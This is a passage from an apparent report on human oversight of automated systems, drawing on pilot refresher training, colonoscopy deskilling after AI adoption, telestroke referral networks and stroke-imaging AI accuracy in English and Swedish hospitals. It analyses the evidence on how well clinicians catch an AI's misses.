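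The seven pilots who said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the other nine. A comparison this small could easily miss a moderate benefit, but earlier research points the same way. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, by Casner, Geven and Williams, as a test of whether current emergency training works. According to Aviation Week's *NASA: Airline Pilot Training Regimen May Be Too Predictable*, the responses of the study's 18 experienced Boeing 747 pilots suggested that refresher sessions were not building skill in handling unexpected but realistic problems.

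Signal detection theory offers one explanation. In an announced exercise, the prevalence of the failure is 100%, and the pilot knows this and only has to carry out the response. On a real flight, the pilot first has to recognise the failure from a confusing set of readings, after many flights on which it almost never occurred. Announced practice can teach the response, but it gives little training in recognition and does not correct a criterion that has become too strict.

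### Recurrent simulator training and its limits

Airlines try to maintain pilots' rarely used skills by sending them back to the simulator at fixed intervals. Records for the crew of Air France flight 447 show training and checks roughly every six months. American rules allow pilots to fly in clear weather without passengers after nearly two years without practice, but set a six-month limit for flying on instruments, which demands more mental work. The armed forces have a similar problem on a larger scale. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers.

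Pilots who train every six months may still go years without practising a particular failure. If a programme covers 40 failures and each session has room for five, each failure comes up once every four years. A hospital that gave its doctors yearly training on unusual scans would have the same problem. To judge whether the training is frequent enough, it would need to record when each doctor last practised each type of case.

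Simulator training has some limits that more sessions would not remove. The BEA concluded that simulators cannot reproduce all the ways airspeed readings can fail, or the shock of a real failure when the crew knows the scenario. Bainbridge had pointed out that trainers cannot simulate a fault nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies, and using simulators for unlikely events known to the trainer but not the trainee.

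The Flight Safety Foundation describes one such strategy, which pilots learned in a briefing and an hour of simulator practice. They bring the nose to the horizon, set power to 80%, level the wings, analyse the problem and then decide what to do. Pilots can start this routine before they know what has failed. They also steady the plane before they look for the cause, whereas the crew of flight 447 began looking for it before their flight path was stable.

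Another approach is to create more events during normal work, as airports do by inserting test images of threats into scans. Bainbridge warned against making the machine fail more often to do this, because operators would stop trusting it. Test images largely avoid this problem, since they add something to find without making the scanner less reliable. Planting errors in an AI system's output is closer to what she warned against. Overseers would need to learn promptly which errors were tests, or they might start rejecting good advice.

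After the accident, the BEA recommended that European regulators require regular practice in handling a plane close to a stall, including at high altitude. This was a sensible response to a gap in training, but Casner and colleagues' results suggest that the value of the practice would depend on whether pilots also practised without knowing what was coming.

### Finding adenomas without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

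Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which these systems raised the detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied what happens when such a system is off. According to Sánchez, they used records from four Polish centres to compare procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the procedures.

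| | Before AI was introduced | After AI was introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Procedures in which the doctor found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors.

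Adenomas were still common in the later period, when doctors found them in more than a fifth of patients, or about eight patients per doctor in three months. The study therefore bears on lost practice in searching without help, not on the effects of low prevalence.

### What else could explain the fall

The observational study did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI or to wait. Sánchez lists long-term trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations for the result. For example, if the later patients were younger, fewer would have had adenomas to find. Statistical adjustment can account for such differences only if they were recorded.

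Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They still performed about 34 procedures each without AI in the later period, and the pilots in the 1971 study kept their hand-eye skills through four months without flying at all, so it would be surprising if the doctors had forgotten how to find adenomas this quickly. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marker and searched less carefully without it. In that case, retraining would do little, but a reminder at the start of each procedure without AI might help. Sánchez also notes that the study does not establish whether the cause lay in the doctors' thinking, their behaviour or the way the centres organised their work.

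A stronger study would introduce AI at different centres at different, randomly chosen times, and compare unaided detection at centres that have it with detection at centres still waiting. Turning the system off for a few months would show whether detection recovers. The existing result is early evidence of lost skill, and it comes from one country. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that measured this kind of loss directly. His review was selective and left out preprints and commentaries, so he may have missed a replication or rebuttal.

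It is not a good reason to stop using AI. If the system adds 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on and costs 6 when it is off, a clinic finds adenomas in more patients overall as long as

share of procedures with AI × gain with AI > share without AI × 6 points

With these figures, the clinic has to use AI in at least 30% to 40% of its procedures. The calculation assumes that the gains in the trials would hold for doctors whose own detection had declined. It also counts all adenomas equally, although an overseer matters most for the ones the AI does not mark. Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors searched without AI, which is related to catching an AI's misses but is a different task.

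Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to have operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. Doctors could similarly do some colonoscopies without AI, but those patients would lose its help. The Polish doctors were already working without AI part of the time, and this did not prevent the decline, if it was real. Doctors could also search recorded procedures with known findings, which would give them unaided practice and feedback without taking AI help away from patients. A required minimum number of procedures, like the minimum number of mammograms for breast screening readers, would maintain unaided searching skill only if it counted unaided searches separately.

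## Remote stroke specialists for hospitals that see few strokes

A hospital whose doctors rarely see a condition can arrange for an expert to help when a case arrives, instead of training the doctors to handle it. Many small emergency departments do this for strokes, which need treatment within hours. The local doctor calls a stroke specialist at a larger hospital, who examines the patient over video. Two decades of studies show where this form of escalation works and where it fails. The studies are about doctors advising other doctors, so they apply to AI oversight by analogy.

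### How a hub-and-spoke network works

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain. In thrombolysis, doctors give a drug such as alteplase to dissolve the clot. They usually have to give it within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms, and only after a scan has ruled out bleeding, which the drug can make worse. In thrombectomy, a specialist team removes the clot mechanically. This can help some patients up to 24 hours after they were last well, but small hospitals have to transfer them to a centre that offers it.

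The large hospital is known as the hub and the small ones as spokes. *Telemedicine networks for acute stroke*, a worldwide survey, found this arrangement in 56 of 85 networks. Demaerschalk, Aguilar and colleagues (2022), in *Stroke Telemedicine for Arizona Rural Residents, the Legacy Telestroke Study*, describe how one with seven spokes worked:

1. An ambulance crew or the emergency staff at the spoke suspected a stroke.
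2. The spoke called a hotline that went straight to the neurologist on duty, who had to phone back within 10 minutes and appear on video within 20.
3. The neurologist assessed the patient by video, usually looked at the brain scan as well, and decided whether the patient should have the drug.
4. Staff at the spoke gave the drug if the neurologist advised it.

Two of the spokes admitted 0 and 10 stroke patients a year. The spokes took a median of 32 minutes after a patient arrived to call the neurologists, who typically phoned back within a minute. Patients who received the drug got it a median of 96 minutes after arrival, so roughly a third of the delay came before the specialist knew about the patient.

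### Video or telephone advice

A specialist could also advise by telephone, which is cheaper and quicker to set up. *Efficacy of site-independent telemedicine in the STRokE DOC trial* (Meyer, Raman and colleagues, 2008) compared video and telephone advice at four spoke hospitals, with 111 patients randomly assigned to each. On video, the specialist could question and examine the patient and look at the scan. Specialists advising by telephone could not speak to the patient and relied on the local radiologist's reading of the scan, according to NEJM Clinician. A committee of stroke experts later judged whether each decision about the drug was correct.

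| | Video | Telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Average stroke severity on arrival (higher is worse) | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| Correct decisions about the drug | 98% | 82% |
| Patients who received the drug | 28% | 23% |
| Bleeding in the brain after the drug | 7% | 8% |
| Deaths | 19% | 13% |
| Time from call to decision | 65 minutes | 55 minutes |

Video clearly led to better decisions than the telephone, but the differences in drug use, bleeding, deaths and recovery after 90 days could all be due to chance. In I.M. Matters' *Help from afar* (2009), the neurologist James Frey argued that the results favored the telephone, because its patients did at least as well and got treatment sooner. Brett Meyer, who led the trial, replied that it was too small to compare outcomes.

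Meyer has the better argument. The patients in the video group had more severe strokes to begin with, which would raise their death rate whatever advice their doctors received. The trial also had almost no chance of detecting a benefit to patients. Video improved the decision for about 16% of patients. If a correct decision raised a patient's chance of a good recovery by 10 percentage points, the rate of good recovery across the whole group would rise by only 1.6 points, and a trial would need about 15,000 patients in each group to detect that reliably.

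The result on decisions comes from a single trial. A smaller pilot trial in Arizona, which Paul, Ryan and colleagues (2016) include in their review *How can we improve stroke thrombolysis rates?*, found no significant difference in correct decisions between video and telephone. But it had only 54 patients, so it is weak evidence against the larger trial.

Video probably works better partly because a specialist on the telephone knows only what the local doctor has noticed and chosen to mention. Nancy Edwards, who ran the stroke programme at a 70-bed hospital in Massachusetts, told I.M. Matters that emergency doctors may play down symptoms on the telephone because they are wary of being sued over the drug. Other conditions that resemble a stroke can be hard to rule out from a description. By analogy, an overseer who escalates an AI system's output should send the original scan or record, because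 a summary will leave out whatever the overseer failed to see.

### Video advice for critically ill children

Small hospitals have the same problem with very sick children. Marcin, Sauers-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Tele-Emergency Consultations on Pediatric Interfacility Transfers*, compared video and telephone advice at 15 rural and community emergency departments in California. They assigned each department to one method for six months at a time, over two years. The study included 696 children whose doctors had asked a children's hospital for critical care advice.

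The children's hospital took in 84.0% of the children in the video periods and 90.6% in the telephone periods. After adjustment for age, severity and study period, the risk of transfer was 7% lower with video. A specialist who can see the child seems better able to judge when the local hospital can cope. Doctors can err by transferring too many patients as well as too few. Those who are unsure of themselves may transfer too many, and a long transfer is hard on a family.

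The true effect of video may be larger, because doctors used it for only 42.5% of the children assigned to it. The researchers did not judge whether each transfer was necessary, so some of the children who stayed might have been better off at the larger hospital. But no child sent home by a participating department came back with a related problem.

The stroke and paediatric trials share a more basic limit. They included only patients whose doctor had already decided to call.

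### Eligible patients whose doctors never called

In *Analysis of Telestroke Usage in Rural Critical Access Emergency Departments*, Arumuganathan, Adcock and colleagues (2023) looked for the patients missing from such trials by reviewing the records of three small hospitals in West Virginia that belonged to a stroke network. In five months, the hospitals had 12,685 emergency visits and diagnosed 57 strokes or transient ischaemic attacks, which are brief blockages that often precede a full stroke.

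The researchers picked out 252 visits in which the patient arrived with a complaint such as slurred speech or dizziness. Of these patients, 32 met the network's criteria for a consultation. Doctors consulted a specialist about 14 of the 32.

These numbers suggest that the doctors get little practice. At this rate, each hospital would see about 46 strokes or transient attacks a year (57 × 12/5 ÷ 3) and 26 patients eligible for a consultation. If six doctors shared the work equally, each would see about eight strokes or transient attacks and four eligible patients a year. Five months during the pandemic may not be typical, but even with twice as many patients, each doctor would see less than one eligible patient a month.

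The records gave these reasons for not calling:

| Reason | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms were resolving quickly | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Doctor felt able to manage without the specialist | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Doctor overlooked the time window for thrombectomy | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Doctor blamed another illness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Symptoms seemed too mild to justify the drug's risks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
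| Patient left against medical advice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A recent stroke ruled out the drug | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In at least 14 of the 18 cases, the doctor had made the kind of judgement about strokes that the network existed to help with. The clearest examples are the three doctors who overlooked the thrombectomy window. They wrongly thought it was too late for the network to help, so they did not call the specialist who could have corrected them.

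The four decisions to manage alone are harder to assess because the study does not report whether these patients got the right treatment. An emergency doctor may be able to handle a straightforward stroke alone, but one who sees four eligible patients a year gets little feedback on whether their confidence in doing so is justified.

All seven cases of those two kinds came from one hospital, which referred only 3 of its 13 eligible patients, judging by the study's figures. The other two hospitals together referred 11 of 19. A local habit, or one or two doctors, could therefore account for much of the overall result. Some of the 18 patients who were not referred turned out not to have had a stroke. The abstract reports strokes in 61% of the 18, or 11 patients, but the paper's counts of strokes do not fully add up. The study is good evidence that a working network can miss many eligible patients,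 but it is too small to show how many a typical network misses.

### Recognising when to call

Escalation helps only if the inexperienced person recognises that the case calls for it. The share of eligible patients who get a correct decision from a specialist is

share whose doctor calls × share of calls that lead to a correct decision

Combining the West Virginia referral rate with the STRokE DOC results gives a rough estimate. If doctors referred 44% of eligible patients, 36% of all eligible patients would get a correct specialist decision by telephone, and 43% would by video. If doctors referred 90%, the telephone figure would rise to 74%. Better advice from the hub can't help patients who aren't referred, though some of them would still get the right treatment from their local doctor.

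Specialists at the hub may be unaware of the problem, since the hub's records contain only the patients they were told about. A network could get 98% of its decisions right even if the specialists never heard about most eligible patients. Finding the missed patients requires searching the spokes' records, as Arumuganathan and colleagues did.

Small hospitals also seem to be worse at recognising strokes. Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, analysed 187,188 stroke admissions in nine American states. In 1.2% of them, an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous 30 days with a diagnosis of harmless headache or dizziness, and so had probably missed the stroke. The odds of a probable miss were 57% higher at hospitals with few emergency visits than at those with many, and 45% higher at non-teaching hospitals than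 at teaching hospitals.

Lack of exposure is one explanation, but the researchers note that large and teaching hospitals may order more tests or admit more patients. Rural hospitals did no worse than those in large cities, which suggests that remoteness itself is not the cause.

Age made a bigger difference. Doctors probably missed 4.0% of strokes among patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.6% among those aged 75 and over. Strokes are much rarer in the young, so this looks like the low-prevalence effect, although young people's strokes may also have less typical symptoms. An earlier study that Newman-Toker and colleagues cite found that doctors missed 64% of strokes with only atypical symptoms and 4% of those with typical ones, so they are more likely to miss the strokes they need the most help with.

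The threshold for calling a specialist should be much lower than the threshold for giving the drug, because a needless call takes half an hour of a specialist's time, while a missed stroke can leave someone disabled. If failing to call about an eligible patient is 50 times as bad as a needless call, a doctor should call whenever the chance that the patient is eligible exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%.

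The West Virginia doctors seem to have waited for much stronger evidence before calling. Of the 18 patients they called about, including four who did not meet the criteria, 16 had a stroke or transient ischemic attack. Arumuganathan and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors were using the service for the right patients, but it could equally be a warning that they called about too few patients. If they had called whenever a stroke was a serious possibility, many more of the patients would have turned out to have something else. A network, or a company whose staff escalate doubtful AI outputs, should worry when nearly every escalated case turns out to be a real problem.

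### Whether frequent contact improves the spoke

Calls to the hub might teach local doctors enough to recognise and treat the next stroke better. Moreno, Schwamm and colleagues (2017), in *Frequent Hub-Spoke Contact Is Associated with Improved Spoke Hospital Performance*, studied 375 patients who received the clot-dissolving drug at 16 spoke hospitals in a Massachusetts network. For every 10 extra consultations a spoke had in a year, patients got the drug 1.3 minutes sooner after arrival. Spokes had between 3 and 137 consultations a year, so at that rate patients at the busiest would get the drug about 17 minutes sooner than patients at the quietest.

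The result was only just statistically significant, and it could have another explanation, since a hospital with an organised stroke team would both call more often and treat faster. MUSC Health's *Stroke-care metrics improve with stroke center certification and coordinators* (2024) describes a study that supports this explanation. Spokes with both a stroke coordinator and stroke centre certification treated patients nearly 20 minutes faster than spokes with neither, before adjustment for other differences. At the rate in Massachusetts, a hospital would need about 150 extra consultations a year to gain as much time.

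*The Need for Structured Strategies to Improve Stroke Care* reports that treatment at an Australian network's rural hospitals did not get significantly faster over two and a half years, even though the hub hospital's team regularly visited them and gave feedback. Each rural hospital saw only 1.5 to 5.2 stroke patients a month, and staff turnover was high, so the experience was spread over many people, some of whom soon left. A hospital can therefore treat stroke patients for years without any of its current doctors having seen many.

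The Massachusetts study also only measured how quickly patients got the drug once someone had recognised their stroke. Frequent contact could make a hospital faster without making its doctors better at noticing unusual cases. A stronger test would randomly assign some spokes to extra contact, such as regular case discussions with the hub, then search the spokes' records for eligible patients whose doctors had not called.

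Many hospitals get little practice even at calling remote specialists. Zachrison, Hayden and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency Departments' Uptake of Telehealth for Stroke Versus Pediatric Care*, surveyed American emergency departments with telehealth services. Of the 320 with remote stroke advice, 170 reported using it less than once a month in 2016, including 37 that had not used it at all. Of the 272 with remote advice for children's emergencies, 201 reported using it less than once a month. A doctor on one of several shifts might go a year or more without using the equipment, and could hesitate to call for that reason alone. Practice calls would be an easy way to prevent this.

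### Less experienced specialists at the hub

The specialist who answers may also lack experience with remote consultations. In Arizona, five stroke neurologists shared 443 of them over 29 months, but one did 180 and another did only 9. Judging a patient on a screen, with an unfamiliar doctor at the bedside, is a separate skill from assessing one in person.

de Havenon, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Less Experienced Telestroke Consultants Are More Likely to Go On-Camera*, compared four consultants who had just finished their stroke training with four who had done remote consultations for an average of nearly eight years. Every one of the 1,092 consultations began by telephone, and the consultant then decided whether to examine the patient by video.

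| | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations that went to video | 79% | 67% |
| Video consultations in which the patient got the drug | 25% | 33% |
| All consultations in which the patient got the drug | 19% | 22% |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the last was not. The researchers conclude that the newer consultants were using video inefficiently. The figures do not show that these consultants withheld the drug from patients who needed it. If they used video for a greater number of doubtful cases, a smaller share of their video patients would need the drug, even if both groups made the same treatment decisions.

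Examining patients more often may be a sensible precaution for less experienced consultants. The study did not check whether any decision was correct, so it cannot show whether the extra examinations prevented mistakes or wasted time. It also included only eight consultants, so the habits of one or two could have affected the averages.

### Calls that do not depend on the local doctor's judgement

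A network can rely less on doctors recognizing when to call the hub by making some calls automatic. A nurse could alert the hub about every patient with certain complaints, before the doctor has formed an opinion. This would have flagged several of the West Virginia patients, including those whose doctors overlooked the thrombectomy window.

Choosing which complaints to include is difficult. Arumuganathan and colleagues searched the records for a list of complaints and found 252 visits, but the search missed 33 of the 57 strokes and transient ischemic attacks. Sixteen of the 33 missed patients had arrived with general weakness, confusion or another altered mental state. Adding these complaints would have increased the total to about 1,500 visits, or roughly 78 extra visits for each additional stroke or transient attack found.

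That is nearly three more patients a day at each hospital. If each consultation took half an hour, as in Arizona, a hub with nine such spokes would need about 12 more hours of specialist time a day. Full video consultations for all these patients would be impractical, but a short check by a nurse at the spoke might be feasible. Newman-Toker and colleagues point to bedside rules for detecting stroke in patients with dizziness or headache without considering their age. Such rules could help with young patients, in whom doctors least expect a stroke.

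Some stroke networks now also use AI to read brain scans and alert the specialist directly, but that helps only if someone at the local hospital has thought to order a scan.

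## One stroke-imaging AI in 26 English hospitals

Between March 2020 and the end of 2021, 26 English hospitals began using the same AI software to analyse the brain scans of people with suspected strokes. Six were comprehensive stroke centres, which offer thrombectomy (mechanical clot removal). The other 20 were primary stroke centres, which can give clot-dissolving drugs but mostly lack neuroradiologists, doctors who specialise in reading brain scans. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to treatment rates and transfer times.

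The evaluation covered an AI system in ordinary use at hospitals with very different levels of experience. But it did not record how often the software was wrong, or whether staff at either kind of hospital noticed the errors.

### What the software marks and who acts on it

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the English health service on treatments and technologies. NICE's *The diagnostic tests* describes three modules in the software, Brainomix's e-Stroke (now Brainomix 360 Stroke), one for each kind of scan:

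| Scan | What the software reports |
|---|---|
| Plain CT | Signs of brain damage from a blocked artery |
| CT angiography, which shows the arteries | Whether a large artery is blocked, and where |
| CT perfusion, which shows blood flow through the brain | The state of the brain tissue, including how much treatment might still save |

At a primary centre, the software analyses a patient's scan within minutes, and a local doctor reviews the scan and the software's report. For a plain CT, the reviewer may be a radiologist, a stroke doctor or an emergency doctor, depending on who is available, but radiologists usually read the angiograms. If the doctor suspects a large blockage, specialists at the comprehensive centre can view the same images and decide whether to accept the patient for thrombectomy.

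The transfer can start quickly. NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* describes an 83-year-old woman who was on her way to the specialist centre in Oxford 25 minutes after reaching her local emergency department.

The angiography module checks only the end of the internal carotid artery and the first parts of the middle cerebral artery. It does not check for clots at the back of the brain, so an unmarked scan does not mean that every artery is clear.

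### Thrombectomy rates before and after

Nagaratnam and colleagues compared two 14-month periods, one before any of the 26 hospitals had the software and one after all of them did. The table shows the share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy.

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 evaluation hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 81 other English hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% |

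Thrombectomy was becoming more common everywhere, so the software cannot account for the whole increase. The odds of treatment roughly doubled at the evaluation hospitals and rose by about two-thirds elsewhere, so the growth factor was 1.24 times as large at the evaluation hospitals (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43). If the odds there had grown only as fast as at the other hospitals, the treatment rate in the second period would have been about 0.9 percentage points lower, with about 140 fewer patients treated.

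Even this figure could be too low or too high. By the end, 69% of the comparison hospitals had also adopted AI, so if such software helps, the comparison understates the benefit. But hospitals were not assigned to the two groups at random, and introducing the software may also have prompted staff to reorganise stroke care. Nagaratnam and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of any such reorganisation.

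### Whether doctors used the AI on patients they already suspected

Once the software was in place, doctors at the 26 hospitals used it for only 53.6% of patients. Of those patients, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. After adjustment for age, stroke severity, previous disability and other factors, the odds of thrombectomy were 1.57 times as high with AI (1.33 to 1.86).

The study has no data on why doctors used the software for some patients and not others. Nagaratnam and colleagues suggest that in some cases a doctor had to send the images to it by hand. A doctor who already suspected a blocked artery would have had more reason to do so. Patients assessed with AI did have more severe strokes and less previous disability, both of which make thrombectomy more likely. When the researchers reweighted the two groups to make them more alike, the odds ratio fell to 1.29 (1.05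 to 1.58), but reweighting cannot account for suspicions that doctors did not record.

The results for clot-dissolving drugs suggest this kind of selection was substantial. Patients assessed with AI had twice the odds of receiving the drugs, even after adjustment. If the software had caused that difference, it should have added roughly 4 percentage points to the hospitals' overall rate. Instead, the rate fell from 15.0% to 13.2%, much as it did elsewhere. Most likely, doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were already good candidates for treatment.

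The evidence on thrombectomy is stronger. An odds ratio of 1.57 among half the patients would raise a hospital's overall rate by about 1.1 percentage points, and one of 1.29 would raise it by a little over half a point. The extra rise of 0.9 points falls between these figures and does not depend on which patients doctors chose. It is reasonable to conclude that introducing the software and the changes that came with it led to somewhat more thrombectomies.

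Four authors work for Brainomix and hold share options, and three of them contributed to the study's conception or design. An outside evaluation body and clinicians independent of the company did the analysis, with funding from a programme within NHS England. This arrangement makes biased calculations less likely, but it doesn't solve the problem of how doctors chose patients.

### Larger gains at primary centres

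The association between AI use and thrombectomy was much stronger at hospitals with less expertise. The odds ratio was 2.34 at primary centres (1.78 to 3.10) and 1.28 at comprehensive centres (1.03 to 1.58). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but selection could contribute to it. For example, if more primary centres let doctors decide whether to send the images, their odds ratio would be more inflated.

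Patients transferred for thrombectomy also left primary centres sooner when AI was used, a median of 128 minutes after arrival compared with 192 minutes without it. Again, a doctor already sure of the diagnosis might have both used the software and arranged the ambulance quickly.

A Swedish study is a useful check because the region it covers introduced the same software at all its stroke hospitals at once. Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, followed 970 thrombectomy patients from one comprehensive centre and six primary ones. For patients who started at a primary centre, the median time from first scan to the start of thrombectomy fell from 120 to 99 minutes. It did not change significantly overall for those who went straight to the comprehensive centre.

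The study had no control group, but it supports the English finding that primary centres gain most. It also suggests the true time saving may be closer to 20 minutes than to an hour, at least in a network that is already fast. Patients' recovery did not measurably improve. NHS England estimates that a 20-minute delay lowers the chance of full recovery by about 1%. 970 patients are far too few to detect a benefit that small.

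Two of the Swedish primary centres each sent only five patients for thrombectomy in the final year. If the software misses one blockage in five, a hospital like that would encounter such an error about once a year, and each of its doctors much less often.

Much of the gain at primary centres may come from reaching an experienced specialist faster rather than from the software's analysis. The platform also sends scans to the comprehensive centre within minutes, and NICE's *Committee discussion* reports that several experts and stakeholders considered this an important feature. A specialist who can see the images may accept a patient they would otherwise have turned down. A trial could separate the two effects by giving some hospitals only the image sharing and others the full software.

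### What stroke AI misses

Several studies have compared the software's output with expert readings. *Diagnostic accuracy of a decision-support software* (Andralojc, Kim and Edwards, 2023) covers 300 consecutive angiograms at a general hospital in Cornwall. *Real world clinical experience of using Brainomix e-CTA software* (Merchant, Choulerton and colleagues, 2025) reports on a year of scans from another English hospital. *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke* (Mair, White and colleagues, 2023) tests an older version on scans from six earlier stroke studies. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) evaluates a competing product, from Aidoc, across ten hospitals.

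| Study | Scans analysed | Scans with a blockage | Blockages the software found | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andralojc and colleagues | 300 | 7% | 18 of 21 (86%) | 35% |
| Merchant and colleagues | 584 | 9% | 39 of 50 (78%) | 50% |
| Mair and colleagues | 466 | 51% | 180 of 239 (75%) | 77% |
| Andersson and colleagues | 2,804 | 8% | 178 of 218 (82%) | 94% |

Mair and colleagues' figures cover the scans that met the manufacturer's guidance, and they count poor blood supply from neighbouring arteries as a blockage. Andersson and colleagues' total includes medium-sized arteries. In large arteries alone, the Aidoc software found 64 of 69 blockages and radiologists reported 60. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies, reports that stroke AI on average found 87% of blockages and left 95% of clear scans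 unmarked.

The software misses between one in ten and one in four blockages, so it needs a capable overseer. At the two English hospitals, half or more of its alerts were false, largely because so few patients had a blockage. Frequent false alarms could lead doctors to discount correct alerts. In Cornwall, radiologists did not report four blockages that the software had marked, although its findings were stored with the scans. The study does not show whether the radiologists had looked at those findings.

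Six of the 11 misses that Merchant and colleagues found were at the end of the internal carotid artery, which the software is supposed to check. *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software* reports even more uneven detection by another product. The product found 87% of blockages in the main trunk of the middle cerebral artery, but 13% of those at the start of the next branches and none at the back of the brain, where its developers had not trained it to detect them.

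The software may also return no result. In Mair and colleagues' study, it failed to process 18% of scans, mostly because uploads failed. In one British hospital's records, the failure rate was only about 1%, so most of the study's failures may have come from how the researchers uploaded old scans.

### Blockages that both the AI and the doctor miss

Some of these accuracy figures are too favourable. Andersson and colleagues had experts re-read only the scans that the software or the radiologist's report had flagged as positive or doubtful. Andralojc and colleagues re-read only those on which the two disagreed. Neither study would have counted a blockage that both the software and the radiologist missed.

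It is possible to estimate how many such cases there were. If the software and the radiologist make independent errors, then

missed by both ≈ (found only by the software × found only by the radiologist) / found by both

In Andersson and colleagues' study, the software found 178 of the 218 known blockages within its scope and the radiologists found 177. If each known blockage was found by the software, the radiologists or both, then both found 137, only the software found 41 and only the radiologists found 40. The formula gives 41 × 40 / 137, or about 12 more blockages that neither found. The real number is probably higher, since faint or unusual blockages are harder for both to find.

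The Cornwall study comes closest to measuring oversight at a hospital without a thrombectomy service. Radiologists there rejected 34 false alarms and found all three known blockages that the software missed. These results are encouraging, but the study's method guaranteed the three out of three, because a blockage that both the software and the radiologist missed would not have appeared in the data.

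### Why a miss is worse than a false alarm in a referral network

When the AI raises a false alarm at a small hospital, the local doctor contacts the comprehensive centre, where a specialist looks at the images and sees that the artery is open. NICE's experts agreed that staff would catch such errors before an unnecessary thrombectomy, though the reviews take up specialists' time and some patients might travel needlessly.

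If the software doesn't mark a blocked artery and the local doctor also misses it, nobody has a reason to contact the specialists. The experts thought staff would probably discover most of these blockages eventually, for instance because the symptoms persisted. By then, the patient may no longer be eligible for treatment.

Merchant and colleagues found that over a year at one hospital, the software marked 78 scans, half of them correctly. A specialist could easily review these, at three every two weeks. The software missed 11 blockages among the 506 scans it left unmarked. About 1 in 12 of all the scans had a blockage, compared with 1 in 46 of the unmarked ones, so the local doctor had to find something rarer with less reason to expect it.

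This also helps to explain why a large benefit at primary centres is not evidence of good oversight there. Suppose doctors at a primary centre find 60% of blockages on their own, and doctors at a comprehensive centre find 90%. These two percentages are invented. Suppose also that both groups accept every correct alert, and that their errors are independent of the software's. With software that finds 39 of 50 blockages, the results would be:

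| | Primary centre | Comprehensive centre |
|---|---|---|
| Found by doctors alone | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Found by doctors with the software | 46 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Increase in blockages found | 52% | 9% |
| Missed by both | 4 | 1 |

The primary centre gains far more from the software but still misses four times as many blockages. An evaluation that counted only treatments would show the gain but not the remaining misses.

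One remedy is for specialists to also read the unmarked angiograms, about ten a week at the hospital Merchant and colleagues studied. A comprehensive centre serving five such hospitals would read seven more scans a day and, under the assumptions above, would find one overlooked blockage for every 115 of them. If that is too much work, the centre could start with patients who have severe symptoms but unmarked scans.

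The Swedish network has a check that takes less effort. Its guidelines tell radiologists who see no obvious blockage on the angiogram to look next at the perfusion scan, where an area short of blood may reveal a blockage they overlooked. The same company's software now produces the perfusion maps, but it works from a different scan, so a blockage it misses on the angiogram may still show up there.

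### NICE's advice on who must review the output

NICE's *Recommendations*, last reviewed in May 2024, allow hospitals to use the Brainomix software and two competitors, RapidAI and Viz, while researchers gather more evidence. A healthcare professional must review every scan. NICE also advises hospitals to keep the reporting procedures they had before the software and to make sure that specialists elsewhere can view the images. It advises staff to be cautious about changing their own findings because of the software's output.

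The advice is the same for every hospital, and "healthcare professional" could mean a neuroradiologist or an emergency doctor who rarely sees a blocked artery. Mair and colleagues go further, recommending that users be able to interpret angiograms on their own. That would be safer, but the hospitals with most to gain from the software are the least likely to have someone who can do this on duty at night.

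Caution about changing one's mind is also better advice for a doctor who suspects a blockage when the software marks nothing. That doctor should still call the specialists. But if the software marks a blockage that the doctor doesn't see, sticking to the first opinion could mean the patient misses treatment, whereas a needless call does little harm. A better rule for a primary centre would be to send the images on if either the doctor suspects a blockage or the software marks one.

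In 2023, NICE's reviewers found no suitable study that compared clinicians' readings with and without the software. A later experiment, *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, made this comparison with 21 NHS clinicians of varying experience. They detected blockages more accurately and in less time with the software. But they read only 20 scans, half of which showed a blockage, so the experiment did not reproduce the rarity that makes the real task difficult.

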